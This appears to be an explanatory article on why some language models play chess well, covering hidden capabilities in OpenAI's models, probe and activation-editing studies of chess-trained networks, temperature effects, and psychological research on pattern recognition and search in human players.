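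Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what the user asks, does not by itself make a model bad at chess. OpenAI describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which plays well, as an InstructGPT-class model, meaning it was heavily fine-tuned with human feedback. Hackaday credits this tuning for the model's success, reasoning that a model trained on instructions should respond well to a prompt that contains them. But OpenAI also tuned text-davinci-003 to follow instructions, and that model almost never finished a game.

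text-davinci-003 played poorly even though it was a completion model and received the same kind of PGN prompt as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Its games lasted only 12 moves on average. Avoiding the chat interface was therefore not enough to make an OpenAI model good at chess. The two models probably played differently because of their training, although OpenAI has not said what chess games either model's training data included.

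Several pieces of evidence suggest that much of the chat models' chess skill survived dialogue training in latent form. Before gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out, Boris Power, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had put GPT-4 at around 1800 Elo, though he gave no details of the test. Slatton found this hard to reconcile with his own failure to get a decent game out of GPT-4 until he saw gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, play. He then concluded that Power was right and that the chat version of GPT-4 did not play as well. Dynomight later improved the prompts for another chat model, GPT-4o, and brought it almost to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct without changing its weights.

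A third clue comes from fine-tuning. Dynomight read the OpenAI employee's post as saying that 100 examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5 in chat mode up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That is too few to teach chess to a model that made an illegal move in 28 of 30 games against Stockfish, but enough to teach it what kind of answer to give. The claim rests on one person's reading of a short social media post, so it deserves less weight than a documented experiment, but it is consistent with the result for GPT-4o.

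None of this separates the effect of dialogue training from the effect of the markers that a chat service puts around each message. A direct test would run the same chat model with and without the markers, then play the same games with the version of GPT-4 that existed before chat training. OpenAI did not give the public a way to do either.

### Why base models from other developers played badly

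With open models, anyone can compare a base model with the chat model made from it. Dynomight found only a small gap in chess skill between the two in other model families, as Rauno reports, and both kinds played badly. If chat training were the main obstacle, the base models should have played much better, so they probably lacked the skill to begin with.

The simplest explanation is that other developers did not include a large, selected set of chess games in their training data. But the test may also have underestimated their base models. One reader of Rauno's post objected that Dynomight had given the base models an instruction, which is not how people normally test them. The objection is reasonable, given how much GPT-4o improved when Dynomight changed its prompt. A fairer test would give the base models only a PGN record, and preferably run them uncompressed at a temperature of 0.

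Dynomight also suggested that the network's design might matter. Karvonen's small models learned to play from game records using the same general kind of network as other language models, so an unusual design doesn't seem necessary, though some designs might learn chess more easily than others. Outsiders can't check this for OpenAI's models because the company does not publish their designs.

Dynomight also suggested that different kinds of training data compete for a network's limited number of weights. A model that must also predict novels, code and news may have few left for chess. If so, the share of chess in the training data matters as well as the number of games. Testing this would mean training several models on the same games while varying the amount of other text, which few organisations could afford to do at the scale of GPT-3.5.

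### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The evidence best fits a combination of two causes: OpenAI's selected games gave some of its models a skill that other developers' models lacked, and the move to chat then hid much of that skill from users. This explanation is still inferred, because OpenAI has not said how many games it used, which models were trained on them, or whether it also used chess in later rounds of training. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may therefore have received extra chess training that other versions did not.

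An evaluator in September 2023 could reasonably have tested only GPT-4, assuming that OpenAI's best model would also be its best at chess. In Acher's setup, GPT-4's rating was about 1300, while an apparently less capable OpenAI model played about 400 points better. A low score for a new model does not show that its predecessors lacked the skill, or even that the new model has lost it. Testing a few older versions, including any completion models, would have revealed the gap with little extra work.

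A strong result from one model version can also make another look better than it is. The correction to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* says that the post understated ChatGPT's chess abilities, but it cites the strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as evidence. Acher tested the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo separately, and it lost the only two games it finished against Stockfish.

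## What the model tracks: the board and the strength of the players

A list of moves doesn't include where the pieces stand now or how good the players are. A network that can infer either will predict the next move better, so training on game records favours networks that do, even if nobody tells them what a board is. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its chess-playing models, so researchers have studied this mainly in small networks they train themselves.

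Karvonen built the best known of these for *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). In his blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), he gives as his reasons the strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello games and found the state of the board in its activations. The experiment worked with millions of random games but not with about 133,000 human ones. Karvonen suspected that the human set was too small, and far more human games exist for chess.

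He downloaded 16 million games from Lichess and trained two GPT-style networks, one with 8 layers and 25 million weights, the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Each processed PGN move lists one character at a time and was trained only to predict the next character. He gave them no board and no rules. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which he estimates at about 1300 Elo. The smaller model's figures were 99.6% and 46%. The models can't have been copying whole games from the training data, because all 100 games he sampled had departed from every training game by move 10.

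### Reading the board with probes

At each character, each layer of these networks outputs 512 numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from them. Karvonen's probes were linear, so each one only multiplied the activations by fixed weights and added up the results:

P = softmax(A · W)

Here A is the 512 activations and W is a table of 512 × 13 weights. The 13 columns stand for the possible contents of one square: six kinds of piece in two colours, or no piece. The softmax function turns the 13 sums into probabilities. Karvonen trained separate probes for every square and every layer on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. None of these games were in the language models' training data.

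The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the larger model and 99.1% for the smaller one. Probes on networks with random weights reached about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty or keep their original piece for much of the game. The rest of the accuracy must come from what the models learned in training.

Accuracy per square overstates how often the whole board is correct. With 64 squares, 99.6% accuracy means about one wrong square in every four boards. If errors were independent, 77% of boards would be entirely correct (0.996 to the power of 64). For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 56%. Errors probably cluster, since misplacing one piece makes two squares wrong, and that would leave more boards entirely correct than these estimates.

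A successful linear probe shows that the activations contain the board position in an easily readable form. A weighted sum can't replay a game, so the network must have worked out the position from the moves. But the probe does not show that the network uses the board to choose its move, since the information could be a by-product with no effect on the output.

An older method tests the model's output directly. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2021) uses prompts in UCI notation that stop after a move's starting square, for example "g1". A model that has kept track of the game should continue with a square that the piece on g1 can reach. Each prompt tests the model's tracking of only one piece.

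### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Karvonen edited that representation. He first found the model's preferred move, such as moving the pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 has a column of weights for "my pawn", which is a direction in activation space. He subtracted a multiple of that column from the activations at several layers, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Then he sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn.

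He repeated this in 5,000 positions. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit raised the smaller model's share of legal moves from 41.0% to 90.4%.

The edit appears to do more than stop the model from moving the erased piece. After the edit, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the altered board but only 85.4% were legal on the real one, so at least 6.6% of its moves were possible only because the piece had gone. Moving the queen to c2, where the pawn still stood on the real board, would be an example. However, the edit was crude and also made the probes' readings of the other pawns less distinct.

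Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) repeated the test in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, using their own 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. They measured how much of the network's probability went to moves that were legal on the board with the piece removed. The edit raised this share from 41.0% to 88.8%.

As a control, Davis and colleagues also tested a random change of the same size. It left the network's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, while the edit left it unchanged in 0.05%, so the direction of the change matters. In one example, after 1. e4 d5, the network gave capturing the pawn on d5 a probability of 75.8%. They then edited the activations as if Black had played e5 instead, which blocks White's pawn on e4. After the edit, the network gave moving the pawn from d2 a probability of 76%.

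Unlike a probe, these edits provide evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board. They don't show that the representation is accurate in every position, or that the network always uses it.

### Where the tracked board fails

The toughest tests come from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks on human, engine and random games, and wrote programs that play White against them and are designed to provoke illegal replies. The most effective program looks one move ahead and picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it answers every legal sequence of moves with a legal move, and none of the 24 networks was sound.

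In ordinary games, networks trained on the larger sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. One of them was trained on the same Lichess games as Karvonen's models, also by next-token prediction. The attacking program forced an illegal move from this network in just under 40% of games that began with ten moves from a training game, 66.7% of games that began with 20 random moves, and 86.4% of games that began with 60. Against an opponent that moved at random, the network made an illegal move in 10.7%, 24.4%, and 49.5% of games from the same three starts. So the near-perfect legality in ordinary games was partly due to playing from positions like those in the training games.

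Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board read by their probes has no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. Changes to the activations that would improve the probe's board were almost unrelated to those that would improve the next move. In the Lichess network, about four-fifths of the illegal moves provoked by attacking the probe's board were also illegal on that board, so the network played them even though the board was accurate enough to rule them out.

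This apparent contradiction with the editing experiments may arise because Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer. In Karvonen's smaller model, editing a single middle layer made up to 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% when the last layer was edited and 41.0% with no edit. By the last layer, the network has presumably already used the board to choose its move, so the board information that remains there no longer affects the choice. Balogh and Jelasity would need to edit the middle layers of their own networks to confirm this explanation.

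Game length also matters. Balogh and Jelasity left games of more than 150 moves out of the training data, and many of the networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point. A system that updated a board after each move, regardless of how many came before, should not fail so suddenly. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that edits to a model's internal representations must get weaker as the game gets longer to keep the output sensible. Models also handle rare events poorly. Most of the illegal moves that Davis and colleagues examined came immediately after a pawn promotion, which happens in only about a third of games.

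Teaching a network the board directly helps but does not remove these problems. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks of four designs to output the complete state of the game after every move. The largest networks, with about 40 million weights, got the complete state right in 99.95% to 99.99% of positions from human games and 96.6% to 99.0% of positions from random legal games of the same length. One design fell from 98.7% to 61.2% when the random games were longer because they continued to their natural end. The state includes castling rights and move counters, and a single error counts as a failure, so unfamiliar move numbers may explain part of that drop.

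Because GPT-4o's weights are secret, researchers can test it only through its outputs. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave it the opening moves of 10,000 real games and asked it to write the resulting position as FEN. They then generated random four-move continuations that were legal on the model's board and checked whether they were legal on the real one. About 60% were legal on both boards after 5 moves of play, and about 1.5% after 50. As Harang and colleagues acknowledge, a model might track a position well enough to play from it and still fail to write it out. GPT-4o's written boards are therefore poor evidence about its internal one, but they get worse as the game goes on, as the small networks do.

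### Reading and raising skill

Strong and weak players make different moves in the same position, so a good predictor should also estimate the players' strength. Karvonen trained his models without player ratings, but his source data included them. He then trained probes on the models' activations between moves 25 and 35 to classify the player with White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time for the larger model, 88.6% for the smaller one, and about 70% for untrained networks.

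The wide gap between the groups made the task easier. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the rating itself, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even poor predictions could not be far off.

The players' skill was easiest to read at the last layer, while the board was easiest to read earlier, at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and layer 12 in the 16-layer model. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the position and some possible moves while it estimates skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it outputs.

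He tested this by changing the estimate. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The result, called the skill vector, is a list of 512 numbers. Adding it to the activations should push the model towards predicting strong play, and subtracting it should push the model towards predicting weak play. For each setting, the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level, either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves. The win rates below count a draw as half a win.

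| Model and start | No change | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the normal start, the skill vector helped only a little. Karvonen thinks there was little room to improve, because the average player in the training data was rated 1690, already above the models' own strength. Random starts cut the larger model's win rate by 53 points. The skill vector recovered half of that loss without any new training or change to the text of the game, so the model already had a latent ability to play these unfamiliar positions better.

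Karvonen's explanation is that strong players don't begin a game with 20 random moves, so a model that predicts the continuation of such a game should predict weak moves. Consistent with this, his skill probe classified the players as weak in 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts. On this account, the model did poorly because it had learned to match the level of play in the game it was given.

His post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* does not settle why the other half was not recovered. The models may generalise poorly to strange positions, or the vector may be too crude to bring out all their ability. The size of the gap is also a little misleading, because even a complete recovery would probably not have meant a return to 69.6%. Twenty random moves can leave either side badly behind, which would pull any player's score towards 50%. The vector may also contain more than skill, since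 the subtraction picks up other differences between strong and weak players' games, such as the more balanced positions in games between strong players.

### A joke opening and implausible games

Carlini had seen the same behaviour in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a few months earlier, when the model answered the Bongcloud, the joke opening, by bringing out its own king. Carlini points out that Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, another leading grandmaster, once played exactly these moves against each other. The reply is therefore a good prediction even though it is a bad move, and it doesn't necessarily show that the model was predicting a game between beginners.

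His puzzle test, in which absurd game histories halved the model's score, is closer to Karvonen's random starts. A program called proofgame made the histories to order. In one, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight.

Carlini offers two explanations. The odd moves may have led the model to infer that the players were weak, and so to predict weak moves, or they may have made its internal representation of the board inaccurate. His score can't show which is right, because it counted both bad legal moves and illegal moves as failures.

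Several experiments could test whether the model has lost track of the board or has inferred that the players are weak. The simplest is to count illegal moves. A model that has lost track of the board should make many of them, along with moves that would make sense only if some piece stood elsewhere, while one that has inferred weak players should make legal but poor moves. An experimenter could also compare histories full of pointless shuffling, which make the board hard to follow without giving the opponent an advantage, with ordinary games between beginners, which are easy to follow but full of mistakes. With an open model, an experimenter could also read the model's internal representation of the board after an absurd history, then add the skill vector and measure how much of the lost playing strength returns.

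Nobody outside OpenAI can edit gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but Acher's games provide indirect evidence. The model hardly ever made an illegal move in games that began with ten random moves, so it had not lost track of the board. Karvonen's random starts also support the explanation that the model plays worse because it infers that the players are weak, at least for the half of the loss that the skill vector recovered. A third piece of evidence comes from Davis and colleagues, who compared activations for different sequences of moves that ended in the same position. These activations were far more alike than activations in general, increasingly so in the deeper layers. But the comparison included only positions that at least ten sequences in the sample had reached. Those must be mostly openings, reached by sensible moves in a different order, and they are very different from the positions in Carlini's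 absurd games.

Balogh and Jelasity's results support the explanation that random openings confuse the model's tracking of the board, since such openings made illegal moves more common in their networks. This confusion and the model's inference that the players are weak probably both occur. The inference seems to have the larger effect after a short random start, but how much each contributes to Carlini's lost half is unknown.

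Maia-2, a chess network rather than a language model, learned to predict the moves that humans of a given rating make, including their mistakes. It receives the position directly, without a game history that could confuse it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones, then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and the accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across the rating settings.

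To test whether the network could still find good moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only its final layer, which turns activations into moves and holds 8.2% of the weights. Before retraining, the network found the best move in 14.4% of positions at settings below 1200. After retraining, it found the best move in 82.8% of positions it had not trained on. Retraining can teach a network something new, but a single linear layer can only recombine what the rest of the network supplies. Most of the gain remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest setting. Maia-2 evidently keeps much of the information it needs to find the best move while it imitates a beginner.

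### Outplaying the players in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model trained to predict players' moves can play better than those players. They trained networks with 50 million weights on Lichess games, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. The model capped at 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from. Each measured rating is based on 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

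Temperature enters at the last step, when software turns the network's scores into probabilities and picks a token. If the network gives token i the score zᵢ, the probability of picking it at temperature τ is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1, these are the probabilities the network learned. Any other temperature raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lower temperatures therefore favour whatever was already most likely.

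Suppose that players find the right move in some position 40% of the time and make one of six different mistakes the other 60%, at 10% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares these probabilities, so the right move gets 0.16 and each mistake gets 0.01. The right move's share rises to 0.16/0.22, or 73%. But if all the players who go wrong make the same mistake, that mistake starts at 60%, and lowering the temperature makes it even more likely.

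| Temperature | Right move, errors scattered | Right move, errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

(The example treats a move as one token. The actual models wrote moves character by character, so the temperature acted on each character.)

Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the players. The right move can win the vote even if no player chooses it more than 40% of the time, as long as their mistakes differ. They also prove that a perfect predictor gets no such benefit at a temperature of 1. If every player contributes equally, the model's probabilities are the average of the players', so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's.

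The details of the games support this account. Lowering the temperature of the model capped at 1000 from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make a terrible one. *Otter* (2026) reports the same effect as a defect in a network built to imitate human players. The network predicts too few blunders because the most common move at a given rating is usually sensible.

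Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from because their mistakes were less varied. In positions common enough to measure, the players' choices did become more uniform as the cap rose. This evidence is at most suggestive, because there were only three models and most middlegame positions were too rare to include. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the mechanism "skill denoising" and treat it as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources.

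Acher found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played much better at a temperature of 0 than at 0.8, which fits the same pattern. A tester who leaves the temperature at a service's default of 1 may therefore be measuring a typical player from the training data, random slips included, when the same model could play considerably better. But a low temperature can't correct a mistake that most of the predicted players would make. If the moves so far suggest two beginners, the most likely next move is still a beginner's move.

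## Pattern recognition and search in human chess players

When a network gives a good move a high probability, it may be responding to patterns in the position, or it may have searched, considering moves and replies in turn and comparing where they lead. Psychologists have argued about the roles of pattern recognition and search in human players since the 1940s. Nearly all accept that good players do both, but they disagree about which one makes a master better than a club player. They have tested this by giving players unfamiliar positions, reducing their time to think, and having them play without seeing the board. All three tests have counterparts in research on networks.

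### Thinking aloud

In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the study that began the dispute. He showed chess players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud until they chose a move. World-class grandmasters chose much better moves than experts (strong tournament players, roughly 2000 to 2200 Elo) and did so sooner. But the grandmasters did not look noticeably further ahead or consider many more positions.

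Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the study with 48 Swiss players and one of de Groot's positions. The table shows averages for de Groot's grandmasters and experts, and for the strongest and weakest of Gobet's four groups (average ratings 2317 and 1699). Depth is in half-moves (single moves by one side).

| | De Groot's grandmasters (5) | De Groot's experts (5) | Gobet's masters (12) | Gobet's class B players (12) |
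|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move (0 to 5) | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 16.7 |
| Positions considered | 35.0 | 30.8 | 58.0 | 33.9 |
| Average depth | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Greatest depth | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

De Groot tested too few grandmasters and experts to show that the two groups search equally. The difference in the number of positions they considered has a 95% margin of error of about 31, calculated from the spread within each group. His data therefore don't rule out that grandmasters typically consider twice as many positions as experts.

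With more players and a wider range of skill, Gobet did find a difference in average depth, which rose by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 Elo points. Maximum depth and the number of positions searched did not differ reliably. The masters took 1.1 minutes to assess the position before they began to search, while the class B players took 4.2. Masters also tended to return to the same first move several times in a row, whereas class A players (1800 to 2000 Elo) jumped between different ones. The deepest line in the study, 23 half-moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests the player could not judge the positions he was reaching, so he continued until he reached a very simple ending.

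A player's rating explained 29.2% of the variance in the quality of the chosen move. After Gobet removed the effects of search depth and the number of positions considered, rating still explained 17.6%, so stronger players chose better moves partly for reasons other than the amount of search. Pattern recognition is an obvious possible reason, but more accurate search is another. Two players can both look five half-moves ahead while only one of them notices the opponent's best reply, and counting half-moves doesn't capture that difference. All of Gobet's results come from a single position.

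### Chunks and templates

De Groot found a much larger difference in memory. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds or less, the grandmasters and masters he tested could put about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon gave a master, a class A player and a beginner five seconds to look at each position. On real middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly from memory at the first attempt, the class A player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the same kinds of pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master had no advantage on these random positions, so his memory was evidently not better in general.

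Their explanation was that the master remembers groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items and each item is a familiar group of four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 or more pieces. To find the chunks, they timed players rebuilding each position and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between two chunks. They also checked whether the pieces within a chunk attacked or defended each other, stood on adjacent squares, or shared a colour or type.

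In chunking theory, recognising a chunk also brings to mind the moves and plans that go with it, so a master can begin with good candidates and search very little. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) cites an early estimate that a master needs 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, and later simulations in which a grandmaster needs at least 300,000.

The original theory had trouble explaining how quickly players memorize positions. It assumed that storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds, but players could remember several boards reasonably well, and an interfering task reduced their recall only slightly.

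Gobet and Simon's template theory proposes that common chunks develop into larger structures with slots. A template for a familiar opening might include the usual pawns and the castled king, with slots for the pieces whose squares vary from game to game. The player can fill the slots quickly instead of storing the whole position anew. Templates also give access to plans, likely moves and a judgement of who stands better.

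The result for random positions also needed correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group outscored the weakest in 12. If skill made no difference, the probability of a result this lopsided would be 0.17%. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, where the master recalled an average of two pieces and the beginner three. The advantage is small, about one extra piece per 400 Elo points, compared with five on real positions. Chunking theory can explain it, because a player who knows more patterns will recognize more of those that occur by chance in a random position.

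These experiments test memory for positions rather than the choice of a move, so they support only part of the theory. Charness and colleagues studied move choice more directly by tracking players' eyes as they decided on a move. Experts were more likely than intermediate players to look at relevant squares in their first five fixations, which take little more than a second and so leave too little time for much search.

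### Evidence for search

Dennis Holding, a psychologist who wrote on chess skill in the 1980s and 1990s, thought that chunking theory exaggerated the role of recognition. He proposed that skill depends on search, on evaluating the positions that search reaches, and on general knowledge of chess. He argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect the differences in their search.

Studies of weaker players support Holding's view. Charness found in 1981 that average search depth rose by about 0.5 half-moves per 200 Elo points among players rated 1284 to 2004, close to Gobet's later figure. The pattern is less clear among top players. Saariluoma gave players tactical positions with a ten-minute limit and found that masters rated around 2200 searched most, considering 52 positions on average, while international masters and grandmasters considered 23. Charness also followed one Canadian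 player for nine years as he rose from about 1600 to 2300, and found no significant increase in depth. But Campitelli and Gobet reported in 2004 that skilled players do search more and deeper.

Holding and Reynolds tried to remove the benefit of recognition. They showed players semi-random positions for eight seconds, then asked them to recall the pieces and later to choose a move. Stronger players did not remember the positions better, but they chose better moves after a few minutes' thought, so their advantage seems not to have come from recognizing familiar patterns.

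Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment in 1999 and added a second memory test after the players had chosen their moves. This time the stronger players did remember more. Schultetus and Charness concluded that the players had formed new patterns while thinking, which helped them find good moves. But cause and effect could be reversed, since a player who analyses a position well will probably remember it better. The experiment shows that skilled players can cope with strange positions if they have time, but not whether they do so through pattern recognition or search.

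Moxley and colleagues tested whether thinking improves on a first impression. In 2012 they gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they could think before moving. The experts did better when they had more time to think, according to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012). However, we would expect thought to help most in complex positions, and extra time also allows a player to recognise more patterns.

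### Playing with less time

Recognition takes a moment and search takes longer, so many researchers have treated fast chess as the central test. If search matters a great deal, players should get much worse when they have to hurry. (For a reasoning model, the nearest equivalent of thinking time is the number of tokens it writes before it moves.)

In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared normal games with games played at about five seconds a move, and found that masters still made relatively good decisions in the fast games. Two grandmasters graded the moves by their own judgement. Their grades for the normal games did not distinguish masters from class B players, who are rated at least 400 points lower, so the grades could also have missed a serious decline in move quality under time pressure.

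Gobet and Simon used stronger players and actual results in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996). Garry Kasparov, then world champion, had played exhibitions against national teams, facing four to eight strong opponents at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament, yet his results corresponded to a rating only about 100 points lower. With four more matches included, his median performance rating was 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points.

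Gobet and Simon called the loss slight, and Gobet and Charness say that Kasparov's reduced level still put him among about the top six players in the world. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, put him at around tenth and doubt that he would have considered the loss slight. By the Elo formula, a 100-point drop lowers a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 36%. The exhibitions also left time for search, since a player facing six opponents at the usual tournament pace of about three minutes a move would still have half a minute for each move.

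With a larger sample of games, Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared rapid and slow games between the same leading grandmasters. The rapid games came from six years of a tournament in Monaco and were played at less than 30 seconds a move. They used a chess program to count blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. At 38 moves a game, about the average for masters, this is one blunder every five slow games and one every four rapid games.

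Chabris and Hearst considered the loss substantial and took it as evidence for search. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, answered that a 36.5% increase in blunders is modest when players have less than a sixth of the time. He also expressed the increase as 0.183% of all moves, which makes it look trivial, though a single blunder can decide a game between grandmasters. He argued more persuasively that nobody can judge the size of the increase without knowing how often weaker players blunder. He also objected that strong players lose many games through small errors that add up, which a count of blunders leaves out.

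Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan in which time had even less effect. They measured how many of the available moves in a position were blunders, which predicted mistakes much better than the player's skill did. The time available made practically no difference unless the player had less than ten seconds. If that result holds generally, the half-minute in Monaco was too long for a severe test.

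### Why fast and slow ratings agree

In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about 7.5 seconds a move, according to The Chess Drum's *Does Speed Kill?* (2004). In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns reasoned that if fast processes account for much of the variation in skill, blitz results should closely match normal ratings. Across three samples of blitz tournaments, the results explained up to 81% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although the players had less than 5% of the usual time.

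Search could still contribute more than the other 19%. Suppose three players have strengths of 1600, 2000 and 2400 in slow chess, and each is 300 points weaker in blitz, without the time to search. Their blitz strengths are then 1300, 1700 and 2100, which correlate perfectly with their slow strengths even though every player lost 300 points. Blitz ratings would not show the loss either, because the gaps between the players haven't changed.

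Blitz reduces search but doesn't eliminate it, so players who search well in slow chess may also search well in blitz. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) found that players can calculate even in speed chess, and that stronger players calculate more accurately. If imagining a move takes about two seconds, as Gobet assumes in one of his models, a player can imagine three moves in 7.5 seconds, and can also think while the opponent's clock is running. Years of practice probably also improve both recognition and search, so a measure of one will predict the other even if both are important.

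Van Harreveld and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring how well the difference in skill between two players predicts who wins, first in games at various speeds on an online chess server and then in world championship matches. Differences in skill became less predictive as the time limits got tighter. In the example of the three players, the better player should win just as often at any speed, because the gaps stay the same. Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. This counted against Burns's expectation that the levelling effect of fast play would shrink as skill increased.

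Random slips could explain some of the levelling in their result, even if search contributed nothing to the players' strength. Players in a hurry make more slips, such as overlooking a piece under attack, and these make any contest less predictable. Comparing types of position helps to separate this explanation from one based on search. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. Tactical positions usually require more exact calculation, so we would expect this pattern if lack of search were part of the problem.

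### Blindfold chess

The closest human parallel to a language model playing from a move list is blindfold chess, in which a player receives the moves in notation and never sees the board. Strong players can do this well. Ericsson and Oliver dictated a position move by move to a near-master, then named squares and asked what stood on them. He answered in about two seconds, in some cases faster than when looking at a board.

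Saariluoma tested how much this depends on familiar chess. He dictated a move every two seconds from real games, from random sequences of legal moves, and from random sequences that could include illegal moves. After 15 moves, masters could recall the position almost perfectly for real games and random legal moves, but did poorly when the moves could be illegal. As the sequences got longer, recall deteriorated much faster for random legal moves than for real games. Saariluoma attributed this to random legal moves only gradually destroying the patterns that masters recognise. Networks trained on game records also track the board less reliably after random openings, though the cause may be different.

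Blindfold players seem to know where the pieces stand and how they relate without relying on a mental picture of the board. Saariluoma and Kalakoski found that blindfold chess mainly uses visual and spatial memory, but that stronger players are better because of what they know about chess, not because they have better imagery. Mechner (2010) notes in *Chess as a Behavioral Model for Cognitive Skill Research* that blindfold masters consistently report that they don't have or use images.

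The grandmasters in Monaco also played blindfold, at about the same speed as their rapid games. They made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves, not reliably more than the 6.85 they made with the board in view. Chabris and Hearst acknowledge that the players may have chosen safer moves when they could not see the board. The two kinds of game differed substantially in the tournaments from 2002 to 2007.

Blindfold play differs from a language model's play in several ways. Blindfold players know the rules and learned chess with a board in front of them, whereas Karvonen's networks had to infer the board and the rules from text. A person must also remember the earlier moves or the resulting position, while a language model can draw on the complete record at every step. A blindfold player who is unsure can stop and reconstruct the position, but a model that answers with a move straight away has only a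 fixed amount of computation for each token. This limit alone doesn't show how far the model can look ahead.

A blindfold master also differs from a language model in trying to win rather than to predict the next move. When a master plays a bad move, a psychologist doesn't usually have to ask whether it was a correct prediction of a weak player's move, as Carlini did with his model.

### How recognition guides search

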